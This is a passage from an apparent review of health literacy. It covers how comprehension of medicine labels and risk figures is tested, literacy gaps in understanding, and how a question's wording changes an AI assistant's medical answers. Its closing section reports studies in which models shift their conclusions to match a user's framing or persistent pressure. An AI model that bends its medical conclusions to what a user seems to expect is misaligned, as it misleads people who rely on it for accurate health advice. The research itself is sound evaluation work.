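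Four of the studies, including the one by Will and colleagues described earlier, allow a comparison between readability formulas and expert judgement. Readability scores improved in 24 of 25 analyses, and experts found no factual errors in 13 of 16. But experts considered the rewritten text understandable in only 5 of 16. Text with better readability scores therefore often failed to satisfy even the experts. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The review's search ended in mid-2025, and some later trials have tested AI-simplified text on readers.

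### When a text feels easy

The simplest way to involve readers is to ask them how easy a text was. *Readability of Chatbot Responses in Prostate Cancer and Urological Care* (Maywald, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 231 conversations between patients and a voice chatbot built on GPT-4 at a urology clinic in Mannheim, Germany. The patients could ask the chatbot whatever they wanted before they saw their doctor.

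The chatbot's answers scored as difficult to read, averaging 43 on a German version of the Flesch Reading Ease scale. Higher scores mean easier text, and US health bodies recommend at least 70. Yet 90.5% of patients agreed that they had understood the technical language, and 87.9% that they had understood the content well. Fewer (70.6%) agreed that the chatbot had explained the information well. Patients' ratings did not correlate notably with the readability scores of the answers they had received.

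The researchers suggest that patients found the answers easier because they could both hear and read them. This is plausible, and a formula made for print doesn't account for pauses or tone of voice. But the patients may also have overestimated how much they understood, or been polite about a chatbot that the clinic had just given them. Maywald and colleagues didn't test what patients had understood or remembered, so their study can't separate these explanations. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little variation for a formula to predict.

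The ratings were also unrelated to education. Patients with little schooling may have understood as much as the others, or they may have understood less and rated themselves just as highly. A developer who relied on ratings would report no gap in either case.

*Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* (Leroy, Kauchak and colleagues, 2022) measured both the perceived and actual difficulty of medical texts. A health educator used software to help simplify four texts from Wikipedia, and 45 people, most of them from a class at an Arizona health centre, each read a mix of original and simplified texts. They found the simplified texts easier, rating them 2.55 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.28 for the originals. Readers of the simplified versions did much better on two of the four multiple-choice questions that followed (57% against 37%, and 59%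 against 33%), but there was no clear difference on the other two. When people wrote down what they remembered, the educator counted an average of 8.1 correct facts for the simplified texts and 7.5 for the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. About two thirds of people gave the main point, whether the text was simplified or original.

The simplification had mixed results on the questions and no clear benefit on the recall test, although the ratings alone would have made it look like a success.

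The study also shows, on a small scale, how badly a readability formula can predict comprehension. Simplification lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade of the asthma text from 13.9 to 11.5, the largest drop of the four, but people didn't answer questions about it any better. It raised the grade of the text on pemphigus, a skin disease, from 12.3 to 14.2, yet people answered questions about that text better. Four texts are too few to establish a pattern, but Leroy and colleagues had earlier found that formulas correlate with how difficult a text looks and not with how well people answer questions about it. PEMAT's developers got a similar result with 12 materials, where school grade correlated at −0.72 with how easy people found the material and at −0.14 with how much they understood. With so few materials, the correlation with understanding could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.47.

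The evidence on perceived difficulty is less consistent. The Mannheim study and another that Leroy and colleagues cite found no correlation between readability scores and perceived difficulty either. None of these studies supports substituting a readability score for a comprehension test.

### Questions, gaps and recall

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and can target the points that matter most for safety. Their main weakness is guessing. If a share *s* of people know the answer and everyone else guesses at random among *k* options, then:

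share correct = *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*

Guessing raises everyone's score, but it helps the group that knows less by a larger amount. For two groups:

observed gap = (1 − 1 ÷ *k*) × true gap

Suppose 90% of people with adequate health literacy and 60% of people with limited health literacy know whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the rest guessed at random, the two groups would score 95% and 80% on a yes-or-no question, so a 30-point gap would look like 15 points. With four options, it would look like 22.5 points. But people who have misunderstood something don't guess at random. They may all choose the same wrong answer, which would make the gap look larger than it would with random guessing.

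*Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that test medicine labels on the public, recommends limited use of multiple choice, with an "I don't know" option where it is used. After a question such as whether John, who has diabetes, can take the drug, the interviewer should ask why. The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option, because people who don't know the answer tend to pick it because it sounds sensible. This is a serious problem for tests of AI assistants, because "see a doctor" is very often what the assistant said, and a person could choose it without having read the answer.

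It also helps to ask the questions before people read the text. In the study by Leroy and colleagues, 78% of people who had read the simplified version got one true-or-false question right, compared with 52% for the original. This looks like a large benefit. But the groups had scored 59% and 33% on the same question before reading, so both improved by 19 points and the simplification may have added nothing. (The paper gives the same 59% and 33% for one of the multiple-choice questions, so one of the pairs may be a misprint.)

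Testers can also use gap-filling, the TOFHLA's method, to measure how easy an assistant's answer is to follow, by removing words and asking people to fill them in. *Literacy-related factors and knowledge of patient rights charter* had nurses in Ghana fill gaps in a 250-word passage and rate how understandable it was, so the ratings can be checked against performance. Gap-filling shows whether people can follow the language, but not always whether they understand the message. Almost anyone can put "tablets" into "Take two ___ by mouth twice daily" without thinking about the daily total. If the tester removes "two" instead, even an excellent reader can only guess the number.

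Free recall doesn't suggest any answers, so it can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to ask about. It also depends on memory, which matters more for an assistant's spoken answer than for one the user can scroll back to. Written recall depends on people's willingness to write as well. Participants in the study by Leroy and colleagues used about 25 different words on average to recall texts of roughly 180 to 630 words. Someone who finds writing hard may understand a great deal but write little, so written recall could exaggerate the literacy gap. Recording people as they speak would reduce this problem.

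Marking recall is slow, and software isn't yet an obvious replacement for a human marker. In the same study, several automated measures of overlap between the text and what people wrote were higher for the simplified texts, but the educator found no clear difference. People can get a high overlap score by repeating phrases they haven't understood. A current language model would probably mark for meaning much better than these older measures, but an evaluator should still compare its marks with a person's.

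### Restating and demonstrating

In teach-back, a doctor or nurse explains something and then asks the patient to explain it back. To use it as a test, the evaluator lists the essential points beforehand and marks each one. For the woman with new blood pressure tablets, these could be that she shouldn't stop them suddenly and should contact her doctor the same day if she faints. Suppose she says, "If I faint, I stop taking them and ring the doctor." She knows whom to contact, but she has dangerously misunderstood what to do with the tablets. A multiple-choice question about whom to contact would not detect this mistake.

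People can also repeat words that mean little to them. Under the European Commission's guideline on medicine leaflets, which Kosovo's medicines agency AKPPM (2025) republishes, interviewers ask participants to use their own words instead of reading from the leaflet. They also word their questions differently from the leaflet so that participants can't just match phrases. Even so, a short instruction like the one on the tablet label is hard to rephrase, and some patients who can state a dose correctly can't count it out.

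Teach-back also favours people who express themselves easily. An interviewer can follow up on a vague answer, but too much prompting gives the answer away. The FDA asks companies to record people's exact words and analyse them alongside the scores, because a person can misunderstand the message and still be scored as correct, or understand it well and be scored as incorrect.

Asking people to demonstrate a task avoids much of this. Under the European guideline, companies can give participants an empty container or a dummy device and watch them use it. Tong (2021), in *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats*, used a task close to a demonstration, having people plan a dosing schedule from labels for fictitious medicines. They had to turn "twice daily" into actual times, which a person who only remembers the phrase can't do. Forty people tested the first set of labels, and another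 20 tested revised versions.

It is harder for people to show that they have understood advice about when to act, because they can't demonstrate in an interview that they will notice signs of an infection days later. Testers can instead describe a situation and ask what the person would do. DMP, Norway's medicines regulator, expects participants in leaflet tests to find the information, answer in their own words and act appropriately in an imagined situation. For an assistant that gives advice about symptoms, the tester could describe how the symptoms change overnight and ask what the person would do next.

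A successful demonstration is the best evidence of understanding among these methods, but someone who fills a pill box correctly in front of an interviewer may still forget the evening dose at home. The FDA states that comprehension results don't predict how people will use a drug, and it relies on separate studies of actual use for that.

### How European regulators test leaflets

Regulators have decades of experience testing health information on the public. For medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, European law requires the leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients it is for. The law doesn't set a method, but the guideline that AKPPM republishes describes one acceptable test, which many companies follow in some form.

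An interviewer meets at least 20 people one at a time, usually after a pilot with three to six others. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part. The interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions aloud, in a different order from the leaflet's, and each session lasts no more than 45 minutes. For each question, the participant has to find the information and then show that they understand it. The company revises the leaflet until it has satisfactory results from 10 people, then tests the final version on 10 more.

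For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must understand it. That is 81% of all participants, so the guideline sets the requirement at 16 out of 20. The leaflet must reach this level on every question, so good results on easy questions about storage can't make up for a badly understood warning.

The test is good at finding faults, which is its main purpose. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor, 2013) applied the same approach to the European regulator's public summaries of its decisions on medicines, with four rounds of 10 people. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the Commission has since called for more rounds of testing during the approval process and more attention to content than to layout.

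Twenty people are too few to measure understanding precisely, though. If 16 answer correctly, the true rate in the population could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The guideline advises companies to try to include people who find written information difficult, but it sets no minimum number and doesn't require separate results for them. If four of the 20 had limited health literacy, all four could fail every question and the leaflet could still pass.

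### How the FDA tests labels

The US approach is closer to what a literacy-based evaluation of an AI assistant would need. The FDA sometimes requires a label comprehension study before a company can sell a drug over the counter, where no doctor explains it. The agency's 2010 guidance on these studies isn't legally binding but shows what it expects.

The company first lists the messages that people must understand, such as the dose or when to stop taking the drug. The messages with the most serious consequences become primary objectives. Before the study begins, the company sets a target comprehension rate for each primary objective, with higher targets for more serious consequences. Participants keep the label in front of them and apply it to invented cases. One of the FDA's examples asks how many teaspoons a mother should give an 8-year-old boy who weighs 52 pounds.

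The study has to include enough people with low literacy to evaluate the primary objectives in that group. Their share of the sample should match the share of US adults with basic literacy. Companies identify them with a test such as the REALM or TOFHLA, and the FDA says education is not a reliable substitute. Their reading skills should range from fourth to eighth grade, or they should have marginal scores on a functional health literacy test. People who can't read English at all may be left out, so the results don't cover the readers who would struggle most.

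A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers is above the target. If the target is 80% and 340 of 400 participants answer correctly, the rate is 85% and the interval starts at about 81%, so the label passes. The European minimum of 16 out of 20 would fail by a wide margin.

The FDA wants companies to report results for people with low literacy separately, but the guidance doesn't say that this group has to reach the target too. Suppose that 80 of the 400 participants have low literacy and 52 of them (65%) understand the warning, compared with 288 of the other 320 (90%). The overall rate is 85%, so the study meets the target, even though the low-literacy rate is probably between 54% and 75%, which is below it. A reviewer at the FDA would see the gap in the report and could ask for a clearer label.

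Every buyer of a drug reads the same label, so one comprehension study can cover them all. An assistant writes a new answer each time, and two people who describe the same symptom may get different advice. Testing whether people understand one answer therefore gives little evidence about whether they would understand the next, so an evaluator has to sample questions and conversations as well as people. Users can also ask an assistant what it meant, which might clear up some of the misunderstandings seen in a fixed-text test, provided that they notice they haven't understood.

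## Who misreads medicine labels, risks and test results

Long before AI assistants existed, researchers compared how well people with different literacy levels understand health information. In most of these studies, the groups saw the same labels, numbers or tables, so the results show differential misunderstanding, in which one group misunderstands the information more often than another.

### Prescription labels

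The label "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" comes from a study by Terry Davis and colleagues. In 2003 and 2004, they interviewed 395 English-speaking patients at three US clinics that mostly serve poor people. The patients looked at five labelled bottles and explained how they would take each medicine. An answer counted as correct only if it included the dose, timing and duration. According to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*, 19% of the patients had low literacy on the REALM, reading at sixth-grade level or below, and another 29% had marginal literacy.

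Among patients with low literacy, 63% misunderstood at least one label, compared with 51% of those with marginal literacy and, according to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*, 37.7% of those with adequate literacy. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, education and number of medicines, patients with low literacy were still 2.3 times as likely to make an error, although the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 4.3.

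About half the errors concerned the dose. Patients often thought they should give a child a tablespoon of amoxicillin instead of a teaspoon, which is three times the correct dose. Most patients (91%) understood "Take one tablet by mouth once each day". They had the most trouble with a label that combined "twice daily" with "for seven days".

The researchers also tested whether patients could act on the two-tablet label. While 84% of patients stated the instruction correctly, fewer could count out the right number of tablets for a day: 80% of those with adequate literacy, 63% with marginal literacy and 35% with low literacy. The researchers acknowledged that these results might reflect numeracy more than reading.

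Limited literacy was more common among patients who failed the counting task than among those who misunderstood a label. Patients with low or marginal literacy were 48% of the sample. The published percentages imply that they made up about 57% of the people who misunderstood at least one label and about 69% of those who couldn't count out the tablets. An evaluator who only asked people to repeat instructions would therefore underestimate the share of errors made by people with limited literacy.

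Warning stickers are also hard to understand. The American College of Physicians Foundation's *Improving Prescription Drug Container Labeling in the United States* (2007) cites research in which 53% of patients had difficulty interpreting the stickers' text and icons. The wording is often the cause. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes interviews with 85 adults, over half of them with limited health literacy, who found most of the warnings confusing. The interviewers recommended replacing "external" with "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" with "limit your time in the sun".

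### Liquid medicine for children

A parent who understands a dose can still measure it wrongly. In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (2016), H. Shonna Yin and colleagues had 2,110 English- or Spanish-speaking parents measure three amounts (2.5, 5 and 7.5 mL) with each of three tools (a cup and two kinds of syringe). A dose counted as an error if it was more than 20% off, so anything from 4 to 6 mL was acceptable for a 5 mL dose.

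In the study, 84.4% of parents made at least one error, but each parent measured nine doses. Healio's *Parents make fewer medication errors with oral syringes vs. dosing cups* (2016) reports that parents got 25.3% of doses wrong on average, and that 68% of the errors were overdoses. About one parent in five measured more than twice the right dose at least once.

*Liquid Medication Dosing Errors by Hispanic Parents* (Harris, Dreyer and colleagues, 2017) examined both health literacy and English proficiency in 1,126 Hispanic parents from the same experiment. Parents who spoke English very well got 12.9% of doses wrong if they had adequate health literacy on the Newest Vital Sign, and 18.8% wrong if their health literacy was limited. Parents with both limited health literacy and limited English got 28.8% wrong. An evaluator who ignored language could easily attribute the whole 16-point gap between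 the best and worst groups to literacy, although the literacy gap was only about 6 points among parents who spoke English very well.

### Risks

The Schwartz numeracy scale comes from a 1997 survey of female veterans in New England. Their median age was 68, and 96% had finished high school. Each woman read one of four descriptions of how much mammography lowers the risk of dying from breast cancer, then estimated her own risk with and without it. Her answer counted as accurate if the difference between her two estimates matched the reduction she had read about, whatever her starting estimate. For example, a woman who reads that screening cuts the risk by a third, and who puts her own risk without screening at 12 in 1,000, should say 8 in 1,000 with it.

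The share of women who gave an accurate answer rose from 5.8% among those who got none of the three numeracy questions right to 8.9% among those with one right, 23.7% with two and 40% with all three. More numerate women were much more accurate whichever description they had read. But 60% of the women who got all three questions right still gave an inaccurate answer, so the task was too hard for most people who would pass a numeracy test.

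The way a risk is described can also mislead. A relative risk, such as "half the risk of stroke", doesn't give the size of either of the risks being compared. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and Edwards, in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, report that relative risks tend to make a difference look bigger and to reduce understanding. According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, systematic reviews have found that relative risks also make people more likely to choose the treatment.

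*Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction* asked men how many of 1,000 average men would die of prostate cancer with and without PSA screening, a blood test. The correct answers were 4 with screening and 5 without. A leaflet could describe this difference as a 20% reduction in deaths or as one fewer death per 1,000 men. The men answered more accurately when the description included the baseline risk (the risk without screening), but more numerate men still did better.

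Another way to express a drug's benefit is the number needed to treat, which is how many people have to take the drug for one of them to benefit. Patients understand it poorly. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes research in which 80% of people agreed that a drug was beneficial regardless of the number they saw.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that writing a risk as "1 in X" makes it seem larger. "1 in 10" tends to worry people more than the equivalent "10 in 100". Sixteen findings showed this effect and six did not. The format also makes risks harder to compare. To compare 1 in 25 with 1 in 40, a reader has to notice that the bigger number means the smaller risk, and then divide. The same risks are easier to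 compare as 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000, because the difference is plainly 15 in 1,000. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, also rate the evidence for this advantage as strong.

Readers can also look at the first number in a rate and ignore the second, which *Beyond Fracture Probability* calls denominator neglect. A side effect in 20 of 1,000 people may then look worse than one in 5 of 100, even though the second is two and a half times as common. Denominator neglect should also make "10 in 100" seem larger than "1 in 10", and an older review cited in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* found that it does. This contradicts the result from Ancker and colleagues, whose evidence is stronger because it comes from many experiments that they graded for quality. Whichever finding is right, Trevena and colleagues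 sensibly advise avoiding "1 in X" and keeping the denominator the same throughout.

### Test results

Many patients now see their laboratory results online before a doctor has explained them. Zikmund-Fisher, Exe and Witteman (2014), in *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients' Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, tested whether people can spot an abnormal value in the kind of table that one US medical centre gave its patients. The 1,817 participants were aged 40 to 70, and about half had diabetes. All imagined that they had type 2 diabetes and were trying to keep their haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, below 7%. Their last result had been 6.8%. The new one, either 7.1% or 8.4%, appeared in a table with many other blood results. The table gave the normal range for A1c as 3.8% to 6.4% but did not flag high or low values.

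Only 51% of participants marked the A1c result as abnormal. A statistical model predicted that, among people with diabetes, 77% of those with the highest possible literacy and numeracy scores would do so, compared with 38% of those who scored 3 on both scales, which was near the bottom tenth of the sample. Comparing such extremes makes the gap look large, but both scales were self-ratings, and scored tests might have shown an even larger gap.

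Most participants (69%) said they would contact their doctor before their next appointment. Highly skilled people with diabetes were predicted to be 34 percentage points more likely to do so with a result of 8.4% than with 7.1%, which was barely above their goal. People with low skills were equally likely to call with either result, so an evaluator who counted only their missed calls would overlook the unnecessary ones.

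Extra information sometimes distracted people. Among participants without diabetes who saw an A1c of 8.4%, the share who said they would call fell from 80.5% to 72.8% when the table contained other abnormal values, even though more participants overall noticed the A1c result. The test results were hypothetical, and people might look more closely at their own.

### How the gap varies by task

The table puts these results side by side as error rates.

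| Task | Lower-skilled group | Higher-skilled group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain five prescription labels (at least one error) | 63% | 38% | 25 points |
| Count out a day's tablets | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| Measure a child's liquid dose (parents fluent in English) | 19% | 13% | 6 points |
| Apply the benefit of mammography to one's own risk | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Spot a high A1c result (people with diabetes) | 62% | 23% | 39 points |

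These gaps are only roughly comparable, because each study divided people differently. For example, the dosing study put everyone below the adequate cut-off in one group, while the figures for labels and tablets leave out people with marginal literacy. But the largest gaps are in tasks where people had to work something out from numbers. Smith, Curtis and colleagues (2015) found in *ABCs or 123s* that literacy and numeracy each predicted how well older adults performed health tasks, even though the two are highly correlated.

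### Hospital stays and deaths

It is much harder to show that these errors make people ill. The American College of Physicians Foundation cites an estimate of about 1.5 million preventable injuries from medicines each year in the United States, more than a third of them among outpatients. The estimate doesn't count how many involved a misread label or measure how well the patients could read. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues cite studies that link low health literacy to accidentally not following hospital discharge instructions and to higher mortality.

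People with limited health literacy are older, poorer and sicker on average, and these differences alone could produce a large gap in deaths. Suppose that 5% of older people and 1% of younger people die each year, whatever their literacy. If older people make up 60% of those with limited health literacy and 20% of everyone else, the yearly death rates will be 3.4% and 1.8%. The first rate is nearly twice the second, entirely because of age.

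Researchers can adjust the gap in deaths for age, income and illness, but if they measure poverty or illness only roughly, some of the gap those factors cause will remain. Illness can also cause poor reading, as when a stroke damages someone's ability to read and shortens their life. But adjusting for illness could hide a real effect if misreading labels helped to make people ill. The gap in deaths is therefore a poor guide to how many lives clearer information would save.

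Confounding is less of a problem in the comprehension studies, because they measure misunderstanding directly. Davis's patients also came only from clinics that mostly serve poor people, so their incomes probably differed less than those of the general population. Poor eyesight or unfamiliarity with medicines could still explain some of the errors.

### What narrows the gap

Better information can reduce everyone's errors without narrowing the gap. *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 198 caregivers at a US children's hospital to the usual instructions or to about five minutes of extra teaching. The extra teaching included a sheet with a picture of the filled syringe, a demonstration and teach-back. Two to three days after going home, 151 caregivers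 sent in a photo of the dose they had measured. Of those given the usual instructions, 54.2% had measured the dose at least slightly wrong, compared with 30.4% of those given extra teaching.

Among caregivers with limited health literacy, the average error was 3.8% of the dose with the usual instructions and 1.7% with extra teaching. Among those with adequate health literacy, it was 2.7% and 0.6%. The extra teaching reduced the error by 2.1 percentage points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 1.1 points. The relative gap grew, however, because the limited-literacy group's error was 1.4 times the other group's with the usual instructions and nearly 3 times with extra teaching.

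This comparison is weak evidence because the researchers added it after the trial and only 71 caregivers had limited health literacy. The errors were also small. Everyone had received a syringe, and nobody was more than 22.4% off, so nearly all of these doses would have counted as correct in Yin's experiment.

Some programmes have had much larger effects on dosing errors overall. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a trial of HELPix, a programme that includes teach-back. Among caregivers who received it, 5.4% made errors of more than 20% with daily medicines, compared with 47.8% of those who did not. But all three medication trials in the review combined teach-back with help such as pictures, plain language or a dosing device, so they don't show how much teach-back achieves by itself.

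Davis recommended telling patients exactly what time of day to take a medicine. This would spare them from working out what "twice daily" means, but the evidence that it helps people with limited health literacy is mixed. *Evaluation of the design and structure of electronic medication labels* includes a 2016 study by Wolf and colleagues in which a redesigned label helped patients with limited literacy take their medicine as prescribed. A redesign usually changes the layout as well as the wording, so the times of day may not have been what helped. *The impact of textual elements* covers a 2018 study by McManus and colleagues in which explicit times brought no extra benefit for people with limited health literacy.

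The evidence for pictures is better. The same review of electronic medication labels includes a 2017 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which pictograms, together with labels and tools marked only in millilitres, reduced large dosing errors. For risks, Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate differences. A common graphic is the icon array, a grid of, say, 100 figures with the affected people in another colour. Showing only the affected people, though, can change how large the risk seems. People also misread pictures. *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2022) reports that 375 Korean adults misunderstood 9% of pictograms, the same share as for written prescription instructions.

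Rates with a constant denominator make calculations easier on average, but this doesn't show that they help less numerate people more than others. They also aren't best for every task. Benda and colleagues describe a large study in which people were better at answering questions about differences between risks when they saw percentages instead of rates. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared five ways of presenting the effects of breast cancer treatment to women with low and high health literacy. The format made no clear difference to how uncertain or confident either group felt about the decision.

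Changing the dosing tool can reduce errors more than changing the label's wording. In Yin's experiment, the odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with a cup as with a syringe. Syringes reduced errors at every level of health literacy, but more so for English speakers, so switching to them could help everyone and still widen the gap between language groups.

Background information may mainly help people who already read well. All participants in the A1c study read that their goal was below 7%. Among those with diabetes, people with higher health literacy were less likely to call about a result of 7.1%, probably because they used the goal to judge the result. Those with lower health literacy seem to have made less use of the same information.

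### Which errors an assistant could repeat

An assistant could easily cause several of these errors while giving accurate advice. It might repeat "two tablets twice daily" without saying that this makes four a day, or give a child's dose in teaspoons. When comparing two drugs, it might quote "30% lower risk" from one source and "1 in 40" from another. When a user pastes in a lab report, it might list every value with its normal range without pointing out the one that matters.

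These error rates may not apply to assistant users. Many of Davis's patients came from a much poorer population than the average user of an assistant. An assistant can also do the arithmetic, for example by writing "two tablets at 8 in the morning and two at 8 in the evening". But a prescription label is only a line or two long, while an assistant may put the same instruction in the middle of several paragraphs. The user then has to find it, and about half of the participants in the A1c study failed to pick out one abnormal number from a single page.

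## How the wording of a question changes the assistant's answer

An assistant's answer depends on how the question is worded, so a user with limited health literacy may get worse advice than someone else with the same problem.

The wording of a question can change an assistant's answer in three ways. The person may leave out a fact that the answer depends on. They may describe the fact in everyday words that the assistant fails to connect with the right medical concept. Or their wording may suggest something about them, such as little schooling, and the assistant may answer differently even though the medical facts are the same. Developers need to know which of these is happening because each needs a different remedy. For example, an assistant can ask for a missing fact, but asking won't help if it gives less detailed answers to people who write simply.

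### One complaint written in two ways

The 68-year-old woman in the earlier example feels faint when she stands up. Suppose she started taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, six days ago at 5 mg a day. She also takes a water tablet, which lowers blood pressure further, and this morning she nearly fell.

She could write: "I'm 68 and started ramipril 5 mg for hypertension six days ago. Since yesterday I've had postural dizziness lasting about ten seconds. Is this a side effect?"

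Or she could write: "i keep coming over funny when i get up, nearly went over in the bathroom this morning. is it my age"

| Fact | Technical message | Everyday message |
|---|---|---|
| Her age | Included | Only hinted at |
| The new drug, its dose and when she started it | Included | Left out |
| When the dizziness began and how long it lasts | Included | Left out |
| The near-fall | Left out | Included |
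| The water tablet | Left out | Left out |

The everyday message gives the assistant no reason to suspect the tablets, and the user's own guess is that something else is the cause. But the message includes the most urgent fact, the near-fall. The technical message omits it, which shows that people who write fluently can also leave out important information.

"Coming over funny" could mean dizziness, nausea or a racing heart. A good language model would probably interpret it as dizziness because it happens when she gets up, but software that looks up each phrase in a list of medical terms might not. The lower-case letters and the question about age could also lead a model to respond as if she wanted brief reassurance.

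An evaluator who compared the answers to these two messages couldn't tell whether the wording or the facts made the difference. It would help to add a third message with the facts of the technical one in the style of the everyday one: "i started ramipril 6 days ago for blood pressure, 5 mg. since yesterday i come over funny for about ten seconds when i get up. im 68, is it the tablets". If its answer is worse than the answer to the technical message, the wording is the cause. If its answer is better than the answer to the everyday message, the extra facts probably helped. Most of the studies below make only one of these comparisons, and some mix the two.

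### Missing facts

Even strong models make more diagnostic errors when patient cases leave out key information. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that the error rate rose by up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to diagnose 1,034 computer-generated patients with some of their symptoms withheld. The models named the right broad category of illness in 75% to 84% of cases, but the right narrower group of diagnoses in only 27% to 46%. More capable models had no advantage. GPT-5.5 named the right narrower group in 27% of cases, while Llama 3.3, a much older model, did so in 46%. Having the model rephrase the question before answering made little difference, since rephrasing can't supply missing symptoms.

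*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on patients' questions, such as which side of a non-stick dressing should face the wound. All seven made fewer errors when they had more medical and procedural information, but all still made some. Some questions depended on the patient's situation at that moment, which a medical reference can't describe.

People with limited health literacy probably leave out more, because they have to realise that a fact matters before they can mention it. But none of these three studies compared literacy groups. Leaving things out is also common among users in general. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which models did much worse when laypeople described a medical scenario to them than when they were given the scenario directly.

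### Everyday words and medical concepts

The largest literacy gap in this area comes from a simulation by Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*. They tested a decision aid that asks patients about their history and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 medical profiles from US health records, each with about eight facts, such as the patient's age, a diagnosis or a past procedure. The language model GPT-4.1 played the patients and also ran the aid.

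The researchers generated 500 conversations in which the patients differed in how they spoke and how well they cooperated. Each profile appeared in three literacy styles meant to express the same clinical facts. When asked about medicines, a patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for "my nerves". A patient in the middle style, "functional", might say "I take Prozac every morning", and a proficient patient might use the drug's generic name and say "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily". The patients' replies had average Flesch-Kincaid grade levels of 3.6 in the limited style, 7.6 in the functional style and 11.9 in the proficient style.

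The statistical model that chooses the drug accepts only entries from a fixed list of medical concepts, so the aid must first match the patient's words to an entry. It converts the patient's phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the entries with the most similar embeddings. A language model then picks one of these candidates as the best match. The aid passes on only that entry, so if the correct concept comes second, the patient's fact is lost and a wrong one may replace it.

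| Literacy style | Correct concept ranked first | Correct concept in the top 20 | Correct concept not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 47.6% | 71.5% | 12.0% |
| Functional | 69.6% | 83.1% | 8.8% |
| Proficient | 81.9% | 85.2% | 10.2% |

The gap between limited and proficient patients is 34.3 points when only the aid's first-ranked concept counts, but 13.7 points when any of its top 20 counts. About 60% of the first-place gap therefore comes from cases in which the aid found the right concept but ranked another above it. A system that kept several candidates, or asked the patient to choose between them, might avoid much of this loss.

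The recommendations got worse as well. The researchers measured them with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of the aid's recommendations that were correct) with recall (*R*, the share of the correct recommendations that the aid made):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is high only when both are high. Among cooperative patients, the aid scored 0.48 for those with limited health literacy and 0.73 for those with proficient health literacy. A score of 0.48 could come from a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4, so it isn't the percentage of patients who got the right drug. In the underlying data, a drug counts as successful if the patient took it for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another, which doesn't necessarily mean the patient recovered from depression.

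Everyday vocabulary is probably not the only cause of the gap. A separate model judged that the patients with limited health literacy had expressed 98.4% of their facts accurately, but the scoring rules accepted loose wording. Even a pharmacist couldn't identify the drug or the dose from "my morning pill" for "my nerves", so some of the loss that looks like a translation failure comes from missing information. Medical vocabulary doesn't guarantee success either. Simulated patients with health anxiety used more medical terms than the proficient ones, yet the aid ranked the correct concept first for them only 63.7% of the time.

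A general assistant such as ChatGPT may have a much smaller gap, because it can interpret "my morning pill" using everything else the person has written, or ask what the pill is, instead of having to match each phrase to one entry on a list. The study also covers only one task and a model from 2025, and nobody has checked its simulated conversations against real ones. The result is more relevant to assistants that search a drug database, a medical record or a collection of articles before they answer, because a search can also go wrong when the user's words don't match the source's.

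Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, removed the search step by giving eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed sets of clinical trial summaries. They then asked about the treatments in technical or plain language. One technical question was about "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". The plain version was "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" When the researchers asked a model the same question twice, it reached the same conclusion about the evidence 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain ones.

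Plain wording therefore didn't make the models less consistent when they had the right documents. This only weakly supports the idea that searching causes much of the trouble. The researchers measured the consistency of answers within each style, not whether a plain question got the same answer as its technical version. The plain questions were also only somewhat plainer, with a median of 3.8 on a six-point jargon scale, versus 4.5 for the technical ones.

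### Positive and negative questions

Yun and colleagues mainly tested whether a model's conclusion depends on what the user seems to expect. They asked questions in pairs, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", with the same trial summaries for both. The two answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

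The effect was larger in conversations where the user kept pressing a point of view. The user mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked the assistant to confirm that the treatment was safe (or dangerous), and finally thanked it for its advice. Agreement between the assistant's answers was 78.4% when both conversations were positive and 70.7% when one was positive and the other negative.

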